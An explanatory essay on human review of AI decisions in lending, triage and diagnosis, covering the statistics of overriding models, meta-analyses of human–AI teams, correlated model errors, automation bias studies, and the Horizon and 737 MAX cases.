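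A reviewer's private information, such as a triage nurse's view of how grey a patient looks, must also pass a demanding test. If an AI is right 95% of the time, a sign justifies an override only if it is more than 19 times as common among wrong outputs as among correct ones. Suppose 60% of the patients the model gets wrong look grey, against 2% of the others. The sign is then 30 times as common among wrong outputs, which is enough to justify an override. In 1,000 cases, the nurse would override 49 outputs, correcting 30 errors and replacing 19 correct triage levels with wrong ones, which would raise accuracy to about 96%. If the sign instead appeared in 5% of the patients the model gets right, it would fail the test, though most nurses would still consider it highly informative.

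The danger is that the reviewer counts the same evidence twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a doctor who doesn't realise that the AI's recommendation already reflects the key test results, and counts them again. In their model, a person who treats overlapping evidence as independent can make worse decisions with an informative AI than with no AI. They measure the value of the AI's advice by how much it improves on what the person already knew. By the same measure, a reviewer's value depends on what they know beyond the model's inputs.

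Even a reviewer who is skilled at combining judgements can't always improve on the better of the two. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) divides decisions into kinds of case and proves that, under its model of how people combine the two judgements, a person and an algorithm together can't outperform both working alone if one of them is at least as good as the other in every kind. The nurse can help because patients who look grey are a kind of case that the nurse judges better than the algorithm does.

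### A reviewer who catches errors and makes things worse

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions, of which 30 are wrong, and the reviewer catches 40% of the errors but also overrides 5% of the correct decisions. The reviewer corrects 12 errors and introduces about 48 new ones, so accuracy falls from 97% to about 93%.

This reviewer might look quite good for someone the model outperforms, since they catch two errors in five and reject only one correct decision in 20. But there are 32 times as many correct outputs as wrong ones, so the reviewer overrides four correct decisions for every error they catch. Even before counting the reviewer's pay, the review is worth having only if a missed error does at least four times as much harm as a false override.

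In signal detection theory, rates of 40% and 5% give this reviewer a sensitivity (d′) of about 1.4. The table shows what would happen if the reviewer kept this sensitivity but changed the criterion, the level of suspicion at which they override the AI. It makes the standard assumption that suspicion is normally distributed, with the same spread for wrong and correct outputs.

| Detection rate | False override rate | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Wrong after review |
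|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12.7% | 18.0 | 123.7 | 135.7 |
| 40% | 5% | 12.0 | 48.5 | 66.5 |
| 17.5% | 1% | 5.2 | 9.7 | 34.5 |
| 3.6% | 0.07% | 1.1 | 0.7 | 29.6 |

If a manager tells this reviewer to be more vigilant, the result may be the top row, where the reviewer catches more errors but ends up with more than four times as many wrong decisions as the AI made alone. The bottom row is the best this reviewer can do when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In 1,000 outputs, the reviewer then overrides fewer than two and reduces wrong decisions by less than 0.5, so a bank could reasonably question whether the review is worth paying for.

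The best threshold depends on how common errors are, how sensitive the reviewer is and what each mistake costs, as *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) sets out for people working with automated systems. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *M* the cost of a missed error and *F* the cost of a false override, the reviewer should act when the suspicion they feel is more than

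((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (*F* / *M*)

times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a correct one. With equal costs and 3% of outputs wrong, that is about 32 times. If a missed error costs about nine times as much as a false override, the figure drops below 4, and rates of 40% and 5% become roughly the best this reviewer can achieve. The reviewer who does harm at one bank may therefore be about right for a hospital.

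Better sensitivity helps much more than a better threshold. A reviewer with a d′ of 3 who treats missing an error and spoiling a correct decision as equally bad could catch 19 of the 30 errors and spoil about 4 correct decisions, halving the number of wrong decisions. To become that sensitive, the reviewer would need better evidence or more skill at reading it, since more suspicion only changes the threshold.

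The AI's answer should also change how much evidence the reviewer requires. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) shows that a person aided by a yes-or-no warning system does best with two thresholds for deciding that there is a problem, a lower one when the system has raised an alarm and a higher one when it hasn't. Likewise, a credit analyst should need stronger evidence to refuse an applicant whom a good model has passed than one whom it has failed. A reviewer who does this will agree with the system more often than if they had judged alone, and to an observer this can look just like automation bias.

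Accuracy figures can hide a change in how much evidence people require before they decide. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that two systems may lead to equally accurate decisions while one of them shifts this threshold. In lending, that could mean the same number of mistakes but more wrongful refusals and fewer bad loans, which would harm the refused applicants even if the bank might not mind.

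Langer and colleagues apply the same analysis to unfair outputs. An outcome can show that a prediction was inaccurate, but someone has to choose a standard of fairness before anyone can count the unfair outputs a reviewer caught. If two officers have different ideas of fairness, the same overrides could give them very different detection rates.

### What a weaker judge can still check

All these calculations treat the reviewer as a rival forecaster. A reviewer can also look for signs that the model's usual accuracy doesn't apply to a case, or that accuracy isn't the right test. This takes much less skill than forecasting, and someone who forecasts much worse than the model can often do it well.

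Wrong inputs are the clearest example of an error that such a reviewer can catch. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) examined a tool that helped call workers decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. The tool miscalculated some of its inputs about families' past contact with child welfare services, so some of its scores were wrong. The workers still had the correct history in their data system and were free to contradict the score, which reduced the effect of the errors. A worker who has the right record and time to check it can notice that a family's history is missing without being any better than the tool at predicting harm.

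A model's accuracy also applies only to the kind of people it was built for. Suppose a lender built its model on salaried employees, and a fisherman applies who earns his whole income in four months. If the model's accuracy falls to 60% for people like him while the officer's stays at 80%, the officer is right in about 73% of their disagreements, despite being no better than before. But the officer has to know whom the model was built for, which usually means the provider has to say so. If the officer does not know much about fishermen either, it is more sensible to ask for more evidence than simply to reverse the decision.

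A loan officer can check whether the model used a fact, such as the parental leave in the German mortgage case, by looking at the list of the model's inputs. An officer who marks an applicant down for a recent fall in income is double-counting if the score already includes income. If the bank won't tell its officers which inputs the model uses, they have no way to know which facts the score leaves out.

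A reviewer can catch a breach of a rule without forecasting the outcome. Gaube and colleagues name three grounds on which an overseer may need to step in: professional judgement, established criteria and legal provisions. An officer who finds that a file lacks a required document, or that a loan exceeds the bank's limit for that income, should stop the loan even if the borrower would have repaid it. Some rules are harder to check from one file. A model that treats two groups of applicants differently may produce nothing odd in any single case, so the people who watch its overall performance have to look for such differences.

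A reviewer can be justified in stepping in even when the output is probably right, because missing an error can do much more harm than a false alarm. In a yes-or-no case, the reviewer should act when the chance of an error is above *F* / (*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from a false alarm and *M* is the harm from a missed error. If missing a heart attack is 50 times as bad as doing an unnecessary heart test, the test is worth doing whenever the chance of a heart attack is above about 2%. A nurse may therefore ask for the test while thinking the system's low urgency level is probably correct. But the developer may already have set the system's cut-offs to account for these harms, and a nurse who adds the same margin again will send too many people for tests.

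These checks miss the most common kind of error in lending, in which the inputs are right, the applicant is ordinary and no rule is broken, but the prediction turns out wrong. An officer who predicts less accurately than the model has little basis for catching these errors.

### Testing a loan officer against four conditions

A reviewer needs more than knowledge of what to check. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sarah Sterz and colleagues argue that a person overseeing an AI system is effective if and only if they meet four conditions. They need causal power, the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. They need epistemic access, enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and know what would reduce it. They need enough self-control to choose any available course of action and carry it through. Finally, they need fitting intentions,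 which means wanting to reduce risk with due regard for the other people affected.

In the German banks that HIIG studied, the front-desk employee lacks causal power because they can see a red light but can't change it. The risk analyst has causal power over the yellow cases, which they decide, but not over a mistaken green or red. Sterz and colleagues also don't count "pseudo-options", where a person only seems to have influence, as causal power. The analyst would have only a pseudo-option if a manager routinely reversed every override.

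A reviewer's epistemic access is harder to judge because it depends on the error. A loan officer has enough to notice a mistyped income, but almost none when the system makes a wrong prediction about an ordinary applicant. Asking whether the officer "understands the system" in general therefore makes little sense. A bank would learn more by going through the kinds of error it worries about and asking what an officer would see in each case.

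An officer normally has self-control in the everyday sense, but Sterz and colleagues note that exhaustion can undermine it, as can work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. Time pressure mostly limits what the officer knows, since an officer with two minutes per file won't open the bank statements.

Even an honest reviewer can have intentions that interfere with catching errors. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must prevent unfairness and also invite only the best candidates. These goals conflict when fairness means inviting people who look weaker on paper. A loan officer with a sales target faces a similar conflict when the system approves a doubtful application. Having to explain a decision makes people more attentive, but this accountability can also discourage overrides. An officer who must file a report after every override may let an output stand because the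 reason for doubting it is hard to put into words.

The four conditions help identify where a review process fails. For example, better explanations of the model won't help an employee who isn't allowed to change anything. The conditions are less useful for deciding whether the review is worth having. Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much knowledge is "sufficient", because it depends on the context. The reviewer who caught 12 errors and wrongly changed 48 correct decisions might have full authority, a clear head, good intentions and what most employers would consider plenty of knowledge. The override condition is a stricter test. It requires that the reviewer's information can make the AI more likely wrong than right, or likely enough to be wrong to justify an override when one kind of error does more harm than the other.

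Sterz and colleagues also hold that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make someone morally responsible. On this view, an officer who could not have seen an error would not be morally responsible for missing it, even if the bank had made catching such errors part of the job.

### What the experiments found

According to the calculations, a reviewer who is weaker than the AI will usually make its decisions worse unless they override it very selectively. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. For tasks that involved choosing between set options, this loss was slightly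 larger, at 0.27.

The average combines opposite results. When the AI was better alone, the combination of person and AI performed worse than the AI (−0.54), but when the person was better alone, the combination outperformed both (0.46). In over 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so most of these experiments resemble the reviewer's job.

In the same experiment, people working with an AI did worse than the AI alone on one task and better on another. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was also right 73% of the time, people alone 81% and people with the AI 90%. If people and the AI made errors independently, at least one of them would have been right on about 88% of the hotel reviews and 95% of the birds. People with the AI therefore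 got most of the possible improvement over the better of the two on the birds, but none on the hotel reviews. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves. The calculations fit this hypothesis, but the experiment didn't test it directly.

*Beyond AI advice* gives figures for what people do when they disagree with an AI. Per 1,000 cases, averaged over its ten data sets, people and the AI disagreed about 210 times when the AI was right and 130 times when it was wrong. People switched to the AI's answer in 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. That gives about 175 correct answers out of 340, more than the 130 they would have got by always keeping their own answer, but fewer than the 210 they would have got by always deferring to the AI. On these averages, their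 d′ for telling good advice from bad was only about 0.4. In some of the data sets, though, people with AI advice did beat the AI.

The 2024 analysis predates most of today's generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for only generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35). Only 171 of the results allowed a comparison with the AI alone. The larger loss than in 2024 doesn't show that people have become worse at working with AI, because the two estimates have overlapping margins of error and come from almost entirely different studies. AI agents also searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked just 30 papers at each stage.

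The relevant comparison depends on what a deployer would otherwise do. For a hospital whose nurses would do triage without any AI, it is the comparison with people alone, which is somewhat encouraging. A bank that would otherwise let the model decide needs the comparison with the AI alone, which is much less favourable. Neither analysis directly tests a credit officer's work. The older one is closer to it, because the 2026 analysis excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, and therefore most credit scoring. But the older analysis's experiments mostly used tasks that researchers had created, which give people few chances to phone an employer, correct a record or find information the model didn't have.

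## Do AI errors differ from conventional machine faults?

The plant operators and pilots in the older research were mostly watching for something to break. Engineers call it a fault when a part or program departs from its specification, the statement of what it should do. For example, a pump seizes or a payroll program deducts the same tax twice. A scoring model that approves a borrower who later defaults may have no fault and have made only a statistical error, meaning it worked as its developer built it but was wrong about this case.

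If a model gives each of 20 borrowers a 5% chance of default and one of them defaults, the estimate was exactly right for the group, but the bank has still lost money on a loan the model passed. Nobody can repair the model to refuse that borrower unless some further fact distinguishes the borrower from the other 19. AI systems are also software, so they can have ordinary faults too, as the child-welfare tool did when it miscalculated families' histories.

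### Comparing the two

| | Conventional fault | Statistical error |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone specify the correct output? | Usually, for every input | Usually only as an average over many cases |
| Does the failure show? | Often, as a stoppage or an impossible value | Rarely, since a wrong output looks like a right one |
| Can someone reproduce it? | Usually, though some faults come and go | Yes with a fixed scoring model, less reliably with a language model |
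| Can someone trace and repair the cause? | Usually, down to a part or a line of code | Seldom for a single case |
| Does it repeat at other sites? | A software bug does, a worn part doesn't | Yes, wherever the same model meets similar cases |

The biggest difference between AI errors and conventional machine faults is in how developers specify correct output. A tester can work out by hand what a payroll program should deduct from any salary. No one can write down in advance which loan applicants will repay, so a developer specifies a result for the whole group, such as 95% accuracy on a test sample. A single wrong prediction doesn't breach that specification, and a loan officer who doubts a prediction has no rule to check it against.

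AI errors are also harder to repair for the same reason. A programmer who finds the line that deducts tax twice can correct it and leave the rest of the program alone. A developer who retrains a credit model because it underrates seasonal workers may also change its predictions for everyone else, and has to test whether any of those have become worse.

An error can be easier to reproduce in a credit model than in a machine. A fixed formula gives the same file the same score every time, while a machine with a loose wire may work normally when an engineer tests it. Language models, however, usually choose each word partly at random, so they may answer the same question differently on a second try.

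Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but AI systems often don't. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that the most consequential failures look like ordinary work. Few organisations would adopt a visibly broken system, so the errors that reach a reviewer tend to be plausible. Kasneci and Kasneci also describe a "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much reliance it deserves. Serious failures may be too rare to close the gap. Their paper is a perspective piece without new data, so it can't show how common such failures are.

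### How a working model comes to be wrong

A model learns whatever patterns in its training data help it predict, even if they are unrelated to the cause. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A model trained on those images could score well by recognising the portable machine (a learned shortcut) without learning much about lungs. At a clinic that uses portable machines for everyone, the same model would flag healthy people as sick. A radiologist there would see a confident warning beside a normal-looking scan, with no sign that the model had reacted to the equipment.

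Even a sound pattern can go out of date, which is how drift begins. A credit model built during years of low interest rates has hardly any examples of borrowers whose mortgage payments suddenly jumped. When rates rise, it keeps giving such people the scores that suited the old conditions, because the program hasn't changed. Automated car lending faced a sudden test of this kind in the pandemic.

Accuracy can also differ between groups, often because the training data contain few examples of one of them. If a model is 97% accurate for 900 patients and 77% accurate for another 100, its overall accuracy is 95%. Patients in the smaller group are nearly eight times as likely to get a wrong answer. A nurse who is right 80% of the time on both groups would do much worse than the model on the larger group and slightly better on the smaller one. If the nurse knew only the model's overall accuracy,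 they would defer to it on both.

Language models can invent facts because they generate text that is likely to follow from the text before it, and likely text can be false. A model that summarises a loan file might write that the employer confirmed the applicant's salary when nobody had phoned the employer. The sentence reads just like the true ones around it. To catch the error, a loan officer has to open the file, which is the work the summary was supposed to save. Links to documents help only if someone reads them. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "legitimacy laundering" for cases where a system cites documents that make a conclusion look well supported but don't justify it.

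Many systems also give reasons, like the list the triage nurse sees. Often a second program produces these after the model makes its prediction. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) uses invented credit cases to illustrate how such reasons can mislead. An explanation might cite an applicant's stable employment even though the model doesn't use employment. Software that approximates Shapley values might also list different factors as important on two runs for the same applicant, because each run started from a different random number.

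Martens and colleagues also distinguish why the system refused an applicant from why the applicant is a poor risk. A model can predict well from a fact that merely correlates with default, so an accurate account of the model may explain nothing about the person. The reasons a language model gives for its own answer are also generated text, and they may not describe the computation that produced the answer. If a nurse finds those reasons sensible, that is only weak evidence that the recommendation is right.

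### Checking one model with another

A bank might hope to catch a model's errors by asking a second model from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested over 350 models to see how different such models are. They counted how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong had picked the same wrong answer.

In one data set, 71 models answered 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In another data set, with 349 models and mostly nine wrong options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even after the researchers allowed for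 company and, where they knew it, design. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than chance, because some questions have one wrong option that tempts almost everyone. A few questions may have a mistake in the answer key, in which case the models agree because they are right. We therefore can't infer from the figures how similar the models are internally. But if a bank uses a second model to check the first, it will miss any error the two share, whatever the cause.

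Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 four-option cases wrong, and the deployer sends every disagreement with a second model to a person. If the second model is also 90% accurate and its errors are independent and random, it gets about 10 of those 100 cases wrong and gives the same wrong answer in about 3. The person then sees the other 97. If the second model instead gets 50 of the 100 wrong and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those, 30 errors never reach the person. The 60% comes from Kim and colleagues, but it applies only where both models are wrong and doesn't show how often that happens, so the 50 is invented. A yes-or-no decision, such as whether to lend, has only one wrong answer, so none of the 50 errors would reach the person.

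Developers also use one model to mark another's answers. Kim and colleagues found that the marking model overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own. In some cases it especially overrates models from its own company. It underrates more accurate models, because it marks down correct answers to questions it got wrong. A human reviewer who is weaker than the system has much the same difficulty. A hospital whose supplier quotes an accuracy rate should therefore ask whether people or another model marked the answers.

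Shared errors also matter to the people being judged. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job description. If every employer ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Accurate judgement can also produce this kind of overlap, since 20 employers with perfect judgement would all choose the same quarter and reject the other 75%. But when models share errors, an applicant misjudged by one employer's model is more likely to be misjudged by the next, so applying to many employers helps less than it would if the errors were independent.

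### Endsley's ironies of AI

Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, extended Bainbridge's argument to AI in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). She starts from what she calls the automation conundrum: the more automated a system is, and the more reliable its automation, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and be able to take over. She then lists five ironies.

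AI still isn't very intelligent. It performs badly in situations unlike its training data and lacks a model of cause and effect, so people have to make up for these weaknesses.

Second, people find AI harder to understand as it becomes more intelligent and adaptive. They learn what to expect from a machine by using it, but a learned model has no rules they can read, and its behaviour may change without their knowing.

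Endsley's third irony is that people can compensate for an unreliable machine by watching it more closely when it is likely to fail, but only if they realise how little they know about what is going on. She cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found a very poor correlation between people's awareness of a situation and their own rating of that awareness. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% said they had become more complacent.

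The fourth irony is that more intelligent AI is also harder to understand, which hides its biases and limits, sometimes even from its developers. People also tend to start from the AI's recommendation and look for evidence about it, so its bias can add to their own. *Five AI paradoxes*, an article for which the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority interviewed Endsley, gives the example of an image generator that often shows a man when someone asks for a doctor. Subtler biases are harder to recognise than this one.

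The fifth is that natural language makes an AI system's trustworthiness harder to judge. People usually judge information by where it came from, how old it is and whether anything contradicts it. A chatbot can leave all of that out and make true and false statements in the same confident tone.

Her first irony is the most dated. She was writing about the ChatGPT of early 2023, which she thought could only rephrase the information it had and predict likely words. AI systems have improved a great deal since. The other four ironies don't depend on the first, because they describe problems that grow as AI gets better or more fluent. Her worry about constant change applies most to systems that keep learning in use. Many scoring models stay the same between updates, and a bank can tell its staff when an update arrives. Her paper argues from earlier research, much of it on flying and driving, and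 doesn't test people who review case files.

### Horizon and the 737 MAX

Two disasters involving conventional software are reasons not to distinguish too sharply between AI errors and conventional machine faults. The first involved Horizon, the accounting system that the UK's Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. According to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), bugs in Horizon sometimes made a branch's accounts show losses or gains that weren't real. Some employees of Fujitsu, which developed later versions of the system, knew before the launch that this could happen. For all practical purposes, the Post Office maintained what the inquiry calls the "fiction" that the data were always accurate.

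Postmasters, who ran the branches, began complaining almost immediately. The Post Office held them liable under their contracts for the apparent losses, and between 2000 and 2013 it relied on Horizon's data to prosecute postmasters and branch staff in England and Wales. The inquiry found that courts had wrongly convicted many hundreds of people and that many thousands had been held responsible for losses that never occurred. The journalist Nina Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that victims had received more than £1.7 billion by the end of September 2026.

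Most of what people say about AI errors was also true of Horizon, the Post Office's conventional accounting software. A false shortfall looked like a real one, the bugs appeared intermittently, and every branch used the same system. The law also made it harder to object. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that courts in England and Wales treat computer evidence as reliable unless other evidence suggests otherwise. In principle, rebutting this presumption takes little evidence, but the people who knew about the bugs worked for Fujitsu and the Post Office.

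About 555 claimants took the Post Office to court. In December 2019 the judge concluded that software errors could have caused apparent shortfalls. He put the technical details in a separate document, the High Court's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), because they would have made a long judgment much longer. Conventional software may be traceable in principle, but establishing what this system could do took a hard-fought group lawsuit.

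A conventional program can also work as built and be wrong. According to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, the software that pushed down the nose of the Boeing 737 MAX was meant to prevent a stall. In the two crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, it was acting on a false reading from a single sensor. The software largely followed its designers' specification, which was itself dangerous.

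In both disasters, though, someone with the right information could have said what the correct output was. The money was either missing or it wasn't, and an engineer could have specified that the software should ignore a sensor that disagreed with a second one. But no engineer can write a rule that correctly separates every future defaulter from every good borrower. This is a difference in kind, because a model can be wrong about a person even when nothing is broken and the design could not be better. Better data may reduce such errors, but a particular error may not come from any defect.

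Invented text and generated reasons also seem to be new kinds of error. Horizon displayed false figures, but it didn't generate a false explanation of how the money had disappeared. The other differences are matters of degree. Large conventional systems can also fail unnoticed, behave inconsistently and repeat an error at thousands of sites, and tracing the cause can take years. Much of the harm to postmasters came from an organisation refusing to admit that its system made mistakes, which could happen with any technology.

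The legal presumption that a computer was operating correctly is particularly ill-suited to statistical errors, because a model can operate correctly and still be wrong about the defendant. The government asked for views on the presumption in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The research project Probable Futures responded that it was outdated, partly because criminal justice now uses models whose outputs are only probabilities.

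### The same error under two labels

Reviewers might also treat an error differently because they believe an AI system made it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested this on 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a colleague or an AI grader. The mark was always either too harsh, for a student who had four of five answers right and deserved 8, or too lenient, for a student who had one right and deserved 2. The exercise showed which answers were correct, so teachers could work out the fair mark.

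The teachers then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points away.

| Suggested mark | Average distance, colleague label | Average distance, AI label | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| Too lenient | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

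Teachers corrected overly harsh marks less when they thought the marks came from an AI system. The paper's headline figure, a 22% larger gap, is based on the difference after adjusting for teachers' characteristics, subject and region. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%. For lenient marks, the label made no significant difference, but the interval is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

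The effect of the label was small compared with the error that teachers left in place under either label. Even when they thought a colleague had given the harsh mark, their final grades were an average of 1.4 points from the fair one, although they had the right and wrong answers in front of them. They were even further off on the lenient marks. The experiment had no group that graded without a suggestion, so it can't show how much of this error came from the suggested mark and how much from teachers' own ideas of what the work deserved.

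Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, an article about the study, says younger, more educated and technologically confident teachers were the least likely to challenge a harsh AI grade. The estimated effects were larger for these teachers, at 0.44 to 0.49 points, but the paper's interpretation is more cautious because some of the confidence intervals overlap with those for other teachers.

The paper's explanation of the effect is less convincing. Goulas and colleagues estimate that teachers' views of the grader's ability account for about 73% of it, and they suggest that a harsh AI grader seems more competent. But teachers answered the questions about ability after grading. They also rated human graders as more able than AI graders in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with deference to a more competent machine.

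Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists erred in the opposite direction, giving AI predictions too little weight. So a deployer can't know whether its reviewers will trust AI too much or too little without testing them on its own cases. A lender would have particular reason to test whether its loan officers, like the teachers, let harsh AI decisions stand more readily. If they do, the extra errors would fall on refused applicants, whose repayment the bank never observes.

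## What happens when clinicians review AI findings and triage advice?

Much of the evidence on clinicians who review AI comes from laboratory studies, in which doctors and nurses judge recorded or invented cases and the researchers decide in advance which AI outputs will be wrong. The researchers know every right answer, so they can measure exactly how often reviewers catch errors. Hospital data show what happens to real patients, but no hospital has a full list of its AI system's errors. Reviewers appear to do worse in laboratory studies than in hospitals, partly because researchers plant so many errors.

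### An AI system that got steadily worse

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested in the laboratory whether doctors notice when a diagnostic system begins to fail. Forty-eight participants listened through headphones to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. Eighteen were final-year medical students, 19 were junior doctors working under supervision, and 11 were experienced doctors.

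All participants read that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but the researchers had chosen its answers. It got one of the first ten recordings wrong, four of the next ten, five of the third ten and all of the last ten. Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half recorded their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could change their answer, which is a form of cognitive forcing.

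With the AI's answers available, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI alone scored 90% in the first block, so participants made its results worse while it was working well. In the later blocks they did better than the AI but worse than people did without it. Unassisted accuracy, measured only in the 24 people who answered first, held roughly steady throughout. The AI was wrong about every recording in the last block, so participants detected its errors 58% of the time and ended up with its wrong answer the other 42%.

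Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned the decline unprompted, and 18 (37.5%) did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Participants got no feedback on whether an answer was right, so they could judge the AI only by comparing its answers with their own. When the two began to disagree more often, either could have been wrong. Participants became less confident in their own first answers, although those answers were no less accurate than before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the claim of 96% accuracy led doctors to question their own judgement instead of the AI's.

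Recording an answer before seeing the AI's didn't help. In the last block, people who did so scored 52%, against 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The researchers had predicted the opposite. But each group had only 24 people, and their scores varied widely. The published standard deviations imply a margin of error of about 14 points either way on the 12.5-point gap, so this is weak evidence that answering first does harm. It does make a large benefit unlikely, at least with an AI this bad.

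In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with the image of a different recording to give participants an extra sign that something was broken, so they can't say whether the mismatch or the AI's wrong answers lowered accuracy more. But the mismatch was also present when half of the participants gave their first answers, and those answers didn't become significantly less accurate. It therefore seems unlikely that the mismatch or tiredness alone explains the fall.

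The speed of the decline is a more serious limit. The system went from 90% right to always wrong within 40 cases, whereas ordinary drift might take months and be even harder to notice. The participants also had no patient to examine and little information beyond age group, sex and where on the chest the recording came from.

### How many errors the researchers plant

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious mammograms looked and gave them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. In the main part of the experiment, the suggestion was wrong for 12 of 40 mammograms. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82% to about 46%.

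Researchers plant errors in the AI's findings on 30% of mammograms, a rate few hospitals would accept, because they need enough errors to measure. At an error rate of 2%, a radiologist reading 40 mammograms would see less than one error on average. Frequent errors give people more reason to be on guard, so radiologists may catch a smaller share of errors in practice than in an experiment. But at work they can also check the patient's earlier scans and ask a colleague, and they have a stronger reason to get the answer right.

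*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is. Some of those studies are still worrying. Readers were less accurate when the AI missed a cancer, the same kind of omission error that Skitka's students made in the flight simulator. In a randomised trial, wrong advice from a model misled even doctors trained in how such models work.

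Doctors follow wrong advice from people too. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with advice on the diagnosis that was wrong in two cases. Human experts wrote all the advice, but some participants were told it came from an AI system. The label did not significantly affect participants' accuracy, although the radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought an AI had produced it. A doctor with a low opinion of an AI system may therefore still follow its wrong advice.

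In the same experiment, each doctor received wrong advice on two cases, and 28% of radiologists and 42% of the other doctors got both diagnoses wrong. Those radiologists are not necessarily more gullible than their colleagues, because chance could produce a similar result. Radiologists with wrong advice gave the wrong diagnosis about half of the time. If each case had been a coin toss, 25% of them would have been wrong twice and 25% right twice, and the actual figures were both 28%. A hospital would need a much longer test to find out which of its radiologists are easily misled.

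### Following the AI or making the same mistake

Counting how often doctors agree with a wrong AI answer exaggerates the AI's influence, because they would sometimes have made the same mistake alone. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) describes a way to separate the AI's influence from the doctors' own mistakes. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with virtual patients, played by a language model, who all had hard-to-diagnose conditions. A computer decided at random whether the doctor would see suggestions from a diagnostic assistant during the consultation. When the doctor didn't see them, the assistant still ran in the background, so the researchers knew what it would have suggested.

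When doctors could see the assistant's suggestion, it was wrong in 51 consultations, and the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of them (57%). When doctors couldn't see it, it was wrong in 47 consultations, and the first diagnosis still matched it in 19 of them (40%). Doctors sometimes made the same error without seeing the suggestion, so only the difference between these rates can be the effect of seeing it. After adjustment, the difference was 17 percentage points (95% confidence interval −3 to 37, P = 0.09), which isn't statistically significant and is compatible with no effect or a very large one.

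The assistant helped overall. Doctors could list up to three diagnoses, and the share of consultations in which the right one was on the list rose from 62% to 75%, though consultations took about 35 seconds longer. The share in which doctors put the right diagnosis first rose from 48% to 57%, which could be due to chance. The comparison somewhat overstates the assistant's benefit, because the unassisted doctors weren't allowed to look anything up. The paper lists Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, among its authors' affiliations.

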